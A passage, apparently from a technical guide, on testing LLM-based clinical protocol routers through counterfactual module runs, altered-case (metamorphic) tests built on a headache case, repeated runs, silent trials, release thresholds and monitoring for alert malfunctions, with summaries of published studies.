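| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | The router caused the error |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The correct module is faulty, and the router may be too |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | The router chose well, and the choice mattered |
| Safe | Safe | Safe | The agent recovered, or both modules lead to the same advice |

The wrong module should be plausible, ideally the one the router most often confuses with the right one. An agent given an ankle module for a man with chest pain might notice the mismatch too easily. Each run also needs repeating, since an LLM can give different advice on the same input. When the router has chosen correctly, the first two runs are identical in design, so any difference between them measures this random variation.

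Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, the advice is unsafe in 80 when the agent uses the module the router chose, in 50 when it uses the correct module, and in 400 when it uses the wrong one. A perfect router would then prevent 30 of the 80 unsafe recommendations, and preventing the other 50 would require better modules. The wrong-module result also gives an estimate of 40% for the third factor in the risk formula, how often a wrong selection leads to unsafe advice.

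#### A re-run outside medicine

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) carried out part of this design in *Doctor-RAG*, which despite its name is not about medicine. Their system repairs wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. A small model diagnoses why an answer failed, choosing from four types of error, and the diagnosis determines which repair to run, so it acts as the router and the repairs act as the modules.

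The diagnosis agreed with a larger model's label in 2,544 of 3,131 cases. The system repaired 22.1% of the answers it had diagnosed correctly and 10.5% of those it had misdiagnosed. This difference of nearly 12 percentage points may be due to the correct diagnosis.

Jiao and colleagues then re-ran the 587 misdiagnosed cases with the correct labels and the same repair model, search tool and evidence. The repair rate rose only from 17.2% to 19.8%. The misdiagnosed cases were probably harder to repair even with the correct diagnosis, so comparing them with correctly diagnosed cases greatly exaggerated the effect of routing. A clinical team that compared correctly routed patients with misrouted ones could make the same mistake, because patients with confusing symptoms are hard for both the router and the module.

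The size of the gain also depended on which repairs the system had confused. In 364 of the 587 cases, it confused two types of search failure that have similar repairs. For reasoning errors, which need a different repair, the correct label raised the rate from 33.3% to 39.0%.

The 2.6-point effect is less certain because the repair rate for misdiagnosed cases is 10.5% in one table and 17.2% in another, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the difference came from running the same cases twice, random variation was larger than the measured effect. The labels also came from an LLM, and no run gave the correctly diagnosed cases a deliberately wrong label.

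#### Good routing and poor answers

Kim and colleagues' chatbot shows that nearly perfect routing does not guarantee good answers. They point out that the 94.2% measures routing fidelity, not response quality. Using an LLM as the main judge, they found at least one critical failure, such as a wrong value or a misread trend, in 16 of the 120 answers.

Another version could select only one agent per question, which cut recall from 0.989 to 0.332. Critical failures rose only from 16 to 18. The average quality score fell from 1.797 to 1.695 out of 2, mainly because the answers were less useful and left some requests unanswered. Leaving out agents did surprisingly little damage here, but the questions were about invented checkup records, and the same omission could matter far more for a patient with a torn aorta.

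The Swedish call-takers had a similar problem. With the protocol already in use, they identified the right medical condition in 76.2% of calls but the right priority in only 55%. They must therefore have chosen the right condition but the wrong priority in at least a fifth of all calls, and correcting the choice of condition would not have fixed those errors.

### Automated tests for fixed triggers

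A fixed trigger should always give the same output for the same input, so software can test it without a clinician labelling each case. The tests should concentrate on cutoffs, missing data and exclusions. These are examples for the "sustained" version of the low-pressure trigger, which needs two readings below 65 mmHg, taken 15 minutes apart:

| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 64, then 64 | Fires |
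| 64, then 65 | Does not fire |
| 64, then 64, but both over an hour old | Unknown |
| 64, then 64, with a phenylephrine infusion running | Excluded |
| 64, then 64, with a phenylephrine nasal spray on the drug list | Fires |

Even simple rules can fail when first tested. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* (Niazkhani, Fereidoni and colleagues, 2020) describes an alert system for drugs that may be unsafe given a transplant patient's laboratory results. The team tested it on 250 invented patients and the records of 100 real ones. In the first round, bugs limited sensitivity to 76% and specificity to 96%. The team fixed them and retested until both reached 100%.

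That 100% shows the code follows its rules on those cases. It doesn't predict performance on new patients, because the team used the same cycle of tests to find the bugs and to produce the score. The real patients also left much of the system untested. They set off 260 alerts, of which 249 were reminders about laboratory monitoring. None concerned poor kidney function, although 17 of the 27 drugs had a rule for it.

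Teams can also write the tests before they build the trigger. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes using this approach for an alert that reminds emergency nurses to check whether a patient with a suspected stroke can swallow before giving medicine by mouth. Clinicians reviewed tables listing where the alert should apply, what should trigger it and what should happen after the nurse responds. Software then compared each entry with the settings in the hospital's record system. One test showed that a nurse's response would silence the alert for 2 hours instead of the intended 24, which would have interrupted nurses needlessly.

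The tests for this alert ran in about a second, and all 6,126 of the hospital's checks took under three minutes. A team can therefore repeat them after every software update or change to a code list.

Such tests can't find a mistake in the specification. When Basit and colleagues ran the alert silently on live cases, it fired too rarely. The alert matched the tables exactly, but the tables covered only oral medicines scheduled for a set time, and emergency staff often ordered these medicines "as needed".

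## Testing with altered cases

A labelled test set may contain only one or two examples of a dangerous pattern, such as a patient who gets worse but describes their complaint in the same words. Testers can test for these patterns directly by taking a case, changing a single detail and checking whether the router still picks the right route. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester writes down the expected result before running the router, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

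The expected responses need a clinical source. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes 12 rules of this kind for models that make predictions from hospital records and bases each one on a clinical guideline. For a router, the obvious source is the protocol behind the module.

### Ten versions of one headache

A hypothetical 34-year-old woman comes to an emergency department two hours after a severe headache began while she was reading. The pain peaked within a minute. She is alert, with no weakness and no history of similar headaches. Her systolic blood pressure is 126 mmHg and her haemoglobin is normal.

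The catalogue has a module for subarachnoid haemorrhage (SAH), bleeding around the brain that often comes from a burst aneurysm. Its trigger follows the Ottawa SAH Rule, as Rawson, Somani and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT*. The rule applies to alert adults with no new neurological deficit whose headache peaked within an hour, and recommends investigation if they have any of six features: age 40 or over, neck pain or stiffness, a witnessed loss of consciousness, onset during exertion, pain that peaks instantly, or limited neck flexion. This patient has one of these features, pain that peaked instantly.

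| Change | What the altered record contains | Expected route |
|---|---|---|
| None | The original case | SAH module |
| Worsened vital sign | Systolic pressure of 82 | SAH module and an immediate call to a clinician |
| Worsened alertness | She is drowsy and confused | SAH module and an immediate call to a clinician |
| Paraphrased symptom | "It hit me all at once, like a bat" | SAH module |
| Negated symptom | The headache did not start suddenly but built up over two days | General headache assessment only |
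| Removed laboratory value | No haemoglobin result | SAH module, which requests the result |
| Misleading keyword | "My sister gets migraines" | SAH module, without the migraine module |
| Second condition | She is 30 weeks pregnant | SAH module and pregnancy module |
| Unsupported population | She is 12 years old | A clinician who treats children |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph about an old knee operation | SAH module |

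Haemoglobin matters because severe anaemia makes blood harder to see on a CT scan, so a normal scan is less reassuring. Pregnancy matters because Rawson and colleagues prefer a lumbar puncture to a CT angiogram for pregnant patients who need a further test after a normal CT scan. The agent should use the pregnancy module as well as the SAH module. If a system limits the number of active rules, as Vital Trace does, testers should also add a third and fourth condition.

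The drowsy patient is the most instructive case because the Ottawa rule covers only alert patients. A trigger copied directly from it would drop the SAH module just as she became more seriously ill. This would happen often. *External validation for sensitivity of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage rule* began with 280 patients with SAH at a Japanese hospital and excluded 118 for reduced consciousness and 29 for new neurological deficits, together more than half. According to *Updates on aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, the rule also excludes people with a previous aneurysm. When the rule does not apply for any of these reasons, the system must route the patient to a clinician and never to a routine queue.

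A router that selected the SAH module for every headache would pass the four tests in which the selection should stay the same, so those tests mean little without the ones in which it should change. *MamaReason* (2026) addresses this problem by pairing related clinical presentations and measuring how often a model gets both right. Testers could score a router's original and altered cases the same way.

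### Checking the alteration

LLMs can write altered cases quickly, but a person has to check them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model had to make the smallest plausible change to a case that would make a different answer correct. One of its edits changed a 24-year-old man to a 24-year-old woman. This did not change the answer as intended, but an automated judge still gave the edit full marks for plausibility.

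Software can at least confirm that only the intended detail of a case changed. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) altered one vital sign or demographic detail at a time in the notes of 1,001 intensive care patients. They used a file-comparison program to flag edits that touched other text, then checked the notes by hand. An LLM had extracted the original vital signs, and about 5% of its values were wrong.

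Changing only one finding in a case can also produce an impossible patient. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues sampled very low systolic pressures uniformly from 1 to 70 mmHg, so some notes may describe a talking patient with a pressure of 10. A router's response to such a record is weak evidence of how it would handle real patients. If a fall in blood pressure would normally come with a faster pulse, it is better to change both and record the two changes as one deterioration.

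### What changes the models' answers

**Worsened vital signs.** Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues asked eight LLMs to predict whether each patient would die in hospital, then changed the patients' vital signs. The predicted risk moved in the expected direction after 87.9% of the changes when the models received only a short list of vital signs and demographic details, but after 67.1% when they received the full notes. The predicted outcome flipped in 21.9% of the short versions and 4.4% of the full ones. Many of the changes were too small to justify a flip, but the difference suggests that models give an abnormal vital sign less weight in a long note. Testers should therefore put the altered value in a record of normal length, since a router that responds to a blood pressure of 82 in a three-line vignette may overlook it several pages into a record.

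It is hard to be certain that a paraphrase leaves the medical content unchanged. To check this, *Sense and Sensitivity* also showed the reworded cases to physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. It then analyzed only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. On these, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points after rewording or a change to the patient's stated gender, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. Both models are now old, but the method is still useful, although an unchanged yes/no recommendation doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent.

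Paraphrases of clinical cases should also change the wording less than paraphrases of general queries. *RouterArena* (2025) tests model routers on reworded queries, and its prompt specifies "extremely strong and highly disruptive" transformations. Rewriting a patient's account that heavily could easily turn "worst within a minute" into "very bad". *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes a more realistic variation, in which the same case is presented as a conversation or as a clinical summary.

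**Negation.** In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent LLMs gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Clinical notes use negation differently, so these rates don't transfer directly. Text similarity can also overlook a "no". *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives the example of "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour". One remedy is to store each finding as present, denied or unrecorded, as Singh (2026) does in *NSIDDx*, a design for a diagnostic system. Testers can then see whether a negation was lost during extraction or ignored during routing.

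**Missing data.** Removing a value should not always stop the router. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 clinical scores. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives 2 points for a previous stroke and 1 each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over. A total of 2 or more means high risk, so a patient with a previous stroke is at high risk even if the other values are missing.

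Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals possible given the missing items, and let T be the threshold. The answer is certain if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. For example, a patient with a previous stroke is at high risk regardless of which items are missing. But if the record shows only high blood pressure and doesn't mention diabetes, the total could fall on either side of the threshold, and the right answer is "unable to determine".

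The eight models were nearly perfect when nothing was missing. When the answer depended on missing items, the models recognised this in only 11–64% of cases, depending on the model. In most of the errors the researchers analysed, the model had filled in a plausible value. A prompt that encouraged caution raised the range to 43–86%, but it also made some models refuse to answer when they had enough information. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on cases that could still be decided fell from 81% to 62%.

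Similarly, in the headache case, the router can select the SAH module without a haemoglobin result. If the record did not state how quickly the pain peaked, however, the router could not apply the trigger and should ask the patient. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, treat asking for a fact and handing the case to a clinician as separate actions. In their tests, giving the model Qwen both options prevented some wrong decisions but also some correct ones. The test plan should specify which action is expected, because "did not select a module" could mean either.

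Testers should also try several ways of recording a missing result. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) quotes a response in which a model suggested that the absence of certain tests might reflect "clinical stability" and counted this as protective. A router might therefore treat "troponin: not measured" as a sign of lower risk, yet behave differently if the line were left out.

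When Ramaswamy and colleagues left out test results and examination findings, ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 95% of responses to cases suitable for home care, compared with 34% when it had them. In emergencies, leaving them out slightly reduced the share of responses that understated the urgency, but this difference could be due to chance.

**Misleading keywords.** OrchestraBench's misleading flags defeated a router that relied on labels, and ordinary words can have a similar effect. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested routers that choose between a strong and a weak model. Three open-source routers sent 92% to 100% of very simple coding problems to the strong model, although the weak one could answer them equally well. The routers seemed to respond to the topic rather than the difficulty. A clinical router might respond to the word "migraine" in the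 same way.

Reassurance from relatives or friends also affected ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, adding a comment that played down the symptoms raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though most stayed within the acceptable range. The effect was significant only in these borderline cases, so a test set of textbook emergencies would probably miss it.

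**Irrelevant text.** In *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025), inserting irrelevant but medical-sounding text into neurosurgery questions made every model tested less accurate. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) introduces a similar test and points out that automatic dictation now adds unrelated conversation to clinical notes.

A route that stays the same when a case is altered can be a warning sign. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* reports the effect of deleting different parts of conversations between nurses and patients. Deleting the opening exchange changed how well the models' urgency ratings matched the correct ones, but deleting later exchanges made almost no difference, even though those contained vital signs and history. A router that behaved this way would ignore the paragraph about the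 knee operation, but it might also ignore a stiff neck mentioned in the same place. Testers should therefore put a decisive finding where they put the irrelevant text, and check that the route changes.

### A router that switches between prompts

*Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations* (Harada, 2026) tested a system with a router on worsened cases. Harada wrote 28 synthetic emergency cases in Japanese, covering chest pain, abdominal pain, headache and breathlessness. GPT-5.2 Pro answered each case twice under each of four prompts, giving 56 runs per prompt. Each prompt described a doctor who was either hurried or unhurried, and either lean (sparing with tests) or cautious.

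Four of the cases contained a trap, an action that would be dangerous for that patient. In one, the patient might have had a heart attack or an aortic dissection, and giving anti-clotting drugs before ruling out dissection counted as a safety violation. The other three involved a possible ruptured abdominal aneurysm, suspected meningitis and a severe allergic reaction.

Harada then simulated three routers:

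- **Simple switch:** Start with the hurried lean prompt. Use the hurried cautious prompt's answer if the lean answer contains a safety violation, or sends the patient home with advice on when to return that scores below 3 out of 5.
- **Audit:** Always run both hurried prompts. Use the cautious answer in the same situations, and also when the lean prompt would discharge a patient whom the cautious prompt would admit.
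- **Arbiter:** Run both, and use the unhurried cautious prompt's answer if they disagree about discharge. Otherwise, apply the simple switch.

A separate test ran eight pairs of original and worsened cases twice each, giving 16 comparisons. The worsened patient might have shock, low oxygen or a new neurological deficit. A response failed if it recommended less urgent care than for the original patient, fell below the minimum level of care set for that pair, left out a required action, or gave a discharged patient weaker advice about returning.

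| Strategy | Average tests suggested | Safety violations | Failed worsening comparisons | Average LLM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried lean prompt | 1.95 | 8 of 56 | 10 of 16 | 1 |
| Unhurried lean prompt | 3.00 | 0 of 56 | 10 of 16 | 1 |
| Hurried cautious prompt | 3.38 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 16 | 1 |
| Unhurried cautious prompt | 4.32 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 16 | 1 |
| Simple switch | 2.14 | 0 of 56 | 2 of 16 | 1.21 |
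| Audit | 2.20 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 16 (modified version) | 2.00 |
| Arbiter | 2.21 | 0 of 56 | Not tested | 2.04 |

The simple switch produced no safety violations and used only slightly more tests than the lean prompt. It could not have produced any violations, because the router kept a lean answer only if it contained none and otherwise used an answer from the cautious prompt, which had never produced one. In 8 of the 12 runs where the router switched, the lean answer contained a violation. The trigger could recognise these violations only because Harada had written a rule for each trap, and there may be no rule for the danger a real patient faces.

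The relevant sample is also smaller than 56 runs. Zero violations in 56 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.4%, but *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a companion paper with matching figures, explains that only the trap cases could produce a violation. Each prompt had 8 such runs, and the hurried lean prompt failed all of them. For zero violations in 8 runs, the same method gives an upper limit of about 32%, and those 8 runs came from only four cases.

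The worsening results are less circular because the trigger did not include the worsening test. The fall from 10 failures to 2 is large, but with only 16 comparisons, the true failure rate for the simple switch could be anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. Most of the failing responses recommended a level of care below the required minimum for the worsened patient. This can happen even if the advice for the two versions is identical, and not all of the failing responses became less cautious as the patient worsened.

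Harada chose the routes afterwards from stored answers, so the simulation left out the random variation and unreadable outputs of a live system. Harada also wrote the cases, the traps and the scoring rules, and no independent clinician checked the scores.

These routers switched between a lean prompt and a cautious one, not between disease protocols. Both prompts gave the model the whole case, and the cautious one was a reasonable substitute for the lean one in any patient. No disease protocol can stand in for all the others, so the failure rates don't carry over to a protocol router, though the test design does. Setting a minimum level of care and a list of required actions for each worsened case would catch a router that keeps the same inadequate route. Such a router would pass a simple before-and-after comparison. The trigger and the scoring rule should be separate, ideally written by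 different people.

Prompt wording also matters, since every module contains instructions. *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes* tested a model on 80 cases under three prompt framings, and the framing written for patients had the highest observed rate of safety-critical errors. A team that rewords a module should therefore rerun its altered cases even if the trigger has not changed.

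### Repeating each run

A fixed trigger needs only one run of each wording, but an LLM router can choose different modules for identical text. Suppose it selects the SAH module in 90% of runs, whether the patient says "sudden" or "all at once". If testers run each version once, the two results will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the testers may blame the wording for random variation. They need to run both versions several times and compare the rates. If the router selected the module in nine of ten runs for the original and four of ten for the paraphrase, that would be much better evidence of a wording problem.

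In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models three times on each of 50 cases. Some cases included misleading cues, such as a patient playing down the symptoms. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same level of urgency in all three runs for 78% of cases, the lowest share, and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, did so for 96%, the highest.

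Averages can hide this inconsistency. Claude recommended emergency care in 93.3% of its responses to the 25 emergencies, but in three of those cases (12%), at least one of the three runs did not recommend it. For red-flag modules, testers should report the worst run as well as the average, because a patient usually gets only one run. A consistent route can still be wrong. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 was the most consistent of three models but still made major safety errors.

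Altered versions, like repeated runs, don't count as new patients when testers calculate how many cases they need.

### What altered cases cannot measure

Altered cases can't show how often a problem will occur. If a router fails every test in which a relative mentions migraine, the harm depends on how many patients with a dangerous headache have such a comment in their notes. A hospital has to count these patients in its own records. A separate pass rate for each kind of change is more useful than an overall pass rate, which doesn't estimate accuracy because the testers chose how many cases of each kind to write.

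Comparing two versions of a case also cannot show that the original route was right. If the router sends the 34-year-old woman to the migraine module in the original case, in a paraphrase, and in a version with an added paragraph about her knee, it is consistent but has missed a possible haemorrhage all three times. Clinicians therefore need to label the original case before anyone alters it. They should also label the altered version whenever the change might affect more than the tester intended. For example, changing the woman's age from 34 to 45 adds a second Ottawa feature, so she would still need the SAH module even if her headache had taken half an hour to peak.

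## Silent trial, release and monitoring

Unlike labelled and altered cases, a silent trial can show how the router performs in a working hospital, where notes are half-written and results arrive late. The trial does this without affecting anyone's care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026) points out that live data reflect the real patient mix and workflow, which older data may not.

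Published trials use the terms loosely. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* calls its evaluation of 493 admissions "shadow-mode", but the evaluation was retrospective, so it could not reveal problems with live data. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate clinical AI after development, also notes inconsistent terminology.

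### A silent trial for sepsis

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a silent trial at two emergency departments in San Diego of a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A neural network scores each patient every hour. A score above 0.75 raises an alert immediately. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, an LLM searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and 18 conditions that resemble it. The alert then goes ahead only if sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the LLM finds a suspected bacterial infection. The score therefore determines which patients' notes the LLM searches, although the system is not a protocol router.

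The trial lasted six weeks and included 754 visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. Recall was 70.8% and precision was 58.2%, close to the 72.1% and 52.9% measured on stored records. These results are encouraging because the live notes were sometimes incomplete.

However, the researchers included only patients whose score passed 0.5 at some point. The figures therefore omit patients with sepsis who never reached 0.5, who would count as missed triggers, so the system's recall among all patients is probably lower. Clinicians also reviewed the charts of 50 patients with false alarms, 31 of whom had a suspected bacterial infection, but the paper reports no similar review of patients without an alert.

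The scoring rule is also lenient. An alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis and it was among the top five conditions, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first. If the researchers applied the rule as printed, some needless alerts did not count as false, and the true precision is lower than 58.2%.

### What to log

A silent trial is only as useful as its log. These are invented entries for the constructed patient with chest pain:

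| What to record | Example | What reviewers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data available, with arrival times | Right-arm pressure 160 at 10:02, left-arm field empty | Whether the router overlooked a finding or never received it |
| Modules considered, with scores | Heart attack 0.71, dissection 0.015 | Which modules narrowly missed selection |
| Modules selected and skipped, with reasons | Dissection skipped, below the threshold of 0.02 | Which step caused the omission |
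| Versions | LLM, prompts, triggers, thresholds, code lists | Whether a change in results followed a change in software |
| Failures and fallbacks | LLM timed out, case sent to the senior nurse | Whether the fallback route worked |
| What staff did | CT aortogram ordered at 12:10 | Which skipped patients to review first |

Teams often neglect to track rule versions. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, tried to find out why an alert at a Boston hospital had stopped for two years. The staff's change log had no entry for it and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had looked like.

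The team should also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that staff have missed an emergency. One option is for a clinician outside the treating team to check red-flag selections and alert the treating team if a patient is in danger.

### Auditing the patients the router skipped

Suppose a silent trial covers 20,000 patients and the router selects the dissection module for 600 of them. Clinicians review 300 of the 600 and judge that 50 needed the module. That suggests about 100 of the 600 needed it, a precision of about 17%. Estimating recall would also require reviewing some of the 19,400 patients for whom the router skipped the module.

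Clinicians could next review a random sample of the skipped patients. If they review 600 and find one who needed the module, the estimate is 32 missed patients among the 19,400, and recall is about 76%. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on one case. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 missed patient to 180, so recall could be from 36% to 99%.

It is better to review every skipped patient who has a warning sign and to sample the rest. Warning signs include a later CT aortogram, a death or return visit soon afterwards, or a score just below the threshold.

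| Group | Patients | Reviewed | Needed the module | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 600 | 300 | 50 | 100 |
| Skipped, with a warning sign | 1,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 18 |
| Skipped, no warning sign | 18,400 | 920 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 60 |

Recall is now about 85% (100 of 118). If the last group contained 60 missed patients, recall would be 56% (100 of 178). Doubling the last sample to 1,840 and again finding no misses would raise that 56% to 68%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because these calculations leave out any error in the 100 from the first row.

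At five minutes each, the 2,220 reviews in the table would take 185 hours, or 370 hours with two clinicians per record. Reviewers should see each record only as it stood when the router ran, as with the labelled test set.

### How long to run the trial

If one patient a day needs the module, the 299 patients required to show a miss rate below 1% would take about ten months to arrive. At one a week, they would take nearly six years.

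A silent trial at one hospital will therefore seldom establish recall for a rarely needed module. For such a module, the trial is mainly useful for checking that live data reach the router in the same form as the test cases, so it should cover nights, weekends and preferably a software update. It should also last long enough to establish how often the router normally selects each module.

Shorter silent runs can still find faults. After Basit and colleagues corrected their swallowing alert, they monitored it in silent mode for about another 24 hours before showing it to nurses, and received no reports of faulty firing afterwards. A day is enough for an alert about giving medicines by mouth, but a module that only one patient a week needs would require a longer run.

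### What happens when clinicians see the output

A silent trial can't show whether staff would follow bad advice. That takes a trial in which clinicians see the output.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (who have a three-year diploma in medicine) at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without an LLM that checked their records and gave a green, yellow or red signal. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, in the LLM's favour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

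Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with a red signal and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in only 28.4%. The review did not cover cases that got a green signal but should have had a red one, which would be equivalent to missed triggers.

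The trial found no sign of serious harm from the LLM (GPT-4o, now outdated), but it was too small to detect rare harms. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* gives a rough idea of how often clinicians catch harmful advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from an LLM system in 16 Kenyan clinics and found harmful recommendations in 115. Of these, 67 reached the final record, so clinicians kept out about 42%. None of this advice came from a misrouted protocol, which clinicians might catch more or less often.

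### Deciding whether to release

The team should write down its limits before it sees the silent trial's results. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a router may decide that whatever recall it achieved is good enough. These are example limits for the dissection module:

| Limit | Example | Value judgement involved |
|---|---|---|
| Recall floor | At least 95% | How many missed patients are acceptable |
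| Ceiling on false selections | At most 3 per 100 patients | How much needless work and scanning is acceptable |
| Hazards | No severe hazard without a tested protection | Which harms count as severe |
| Fallback route | In 50 staged failures, every case reaches a clinician within 10 minutes | How long a patient can safely wait |
| Owner | A named doctor who can switch the module off | None |

Tests can only show whether the router meets these limits, so clinicians and patients should help decide whether 95% is the right floor.

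The team must also decide whether the floor applies to the recall estimate or to the lower end of its confidence interval. A router that finds 97 of 100 patients has an estimated recall of 97%, but its 95% confidence interval starts at 91.5%, so it passes only if the floor applies to the estimate. Applying the floor to the lower end is safer for a module where a missed patient can die.

The audited router made about 500 false selections among 20,000 patients, or 2.5 per 100, which is within the ceiling. Its recall of 85% is below the floor, so the hospital should not release the dissection module. The hospital should not release the heart-attack module alone either, because patients with a dissection could then get the wrong module. Modules for similar conditions all need to pass before any is released. An ankle module could be released separately.

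A hospital could also release a router in one department first and set a date for the first review. Similarly, in the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

### Why a working trigger stops working

The best evidence on later failures comes from older rule-based alerts. In their 2016 study, Wright and colleagues investigated four malfunctions at the Boston hospital. They used each rule's normal periods to estimate how many alerts it should have produced, allowing for weekends and long-term growth.

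| Alert | What went wrong | Estimated effect | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed | 9,774 alerts missing over more than three years | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing over 850 days | Researchers reviewed graphs of all alerts |
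| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra | Many users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | An outside drug-classification service failed after a restart | 69,592 extra over 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

These are counts of alerts, and one patient can produce several.

The amiodarone failure was hard to notice because it was gradual. The code changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but patients already taking the drug kept the old code and still set off the alert. The alert also applied only after a year of treatment, so the number of alerts didn't change for the first year. It then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

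*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) classified a larger collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites, which suggests that such failures are common. In 37, the alert was faulty from the day of release, sometimes because of a badly designed code list. The other 31 alerts worked at first. New codes that nobody added to the rule caused 10 of the 68 malfunctions, and defects in the record software caused another 10. In one case, staff had to switch on a flu vaccination alert each autumn, and in two separate years the person responsible was on leave.

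A new version of an LLM router's model may interpret the same note differently without producing an error message. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as tied to one model version. A hospital should therefore keep the version fixed and rerun its labelled and altered cases before accepting a new one. A revised guideline can also make a module outdated while its code still passes every test, so the module's owner needs to watch for revisions.

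Hospital policy and patients change too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic alert about patients without the right infection precautions. Staff began overriding it far more often in April 2023, although nobody had changed the alert and its logic had no errors. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Many nurses at the worst-affected site were new and thought responding to the alert was somebody else's job.

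### Why silence draws fewer complaints

The faulty upgrade in Boston produced suggestions of a mammogram and a cervical smear for a two-month-old boy, which any doctor who saw them would know were wrong. But when a lead-test reminder fails to appear for a two-year-old, the doctor has no reason to suspect a fault, since the child might already have had the test, and busy staff may even welcome getting fewer reminders.

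In one of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection, an outside service that advised on scan orders stopped responding for four days. The hospital normally showed more than 1,000 of these alerts a day, but nobody complained when they stopped, and an automated monitor caught the failure. Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions. Alerts fired when they should not have in 33 cases and failed to fire in 18. The real share of silent failures is probably higher, because most cases entered the collection only after someone noticed them.

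A missed module may be even less visible than a missing alert, since staff may still get a complete answer from another module.

### Watching how often each module runs

Someone therefore has to count selections. The Mayo Clinic team did this for about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, using reporting tools already in the hospital's record system. Eleven of the alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. The team looked for alerts whose frequency had at least doubled or halved, and found three that were rising sharply. It then sorted the alerts by site, department and type of user, showed the results to a panel of over 30 experts, and interviewed staff about an alert the panel did not recognise. One of its main lessons was that each alert needs an owner after release.

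The method suits noisy alerts better than silent ones because it starts with alerts that staff have overridden, and an alert that has stopped completely would not be among them. A rule triggered only when a count halves could also miss a slow decline, such as that of the amiodarone alert, which lost about 29% of its expected firings over the whole malfunction.

The team can use the silent trial to set a normal range for how often the router selects each module. Suppose it usually selects the low-pressure module 40 times a week. If selections are independent, chance alone would nearly always keep the weekly count between 21 and 59. A fall to 15 would stand out in the first week, but a 29% fall, to about 28, would still be within the range. Over four weeks, the normal range is 122 to 198, and a 29% fall would be detectable because the count would be about 113. The team should compare new counts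 with the original range, adjusted for patient numbers and season, because a range repeatedly recalculated from recent weeks would make a slow decline look normal.

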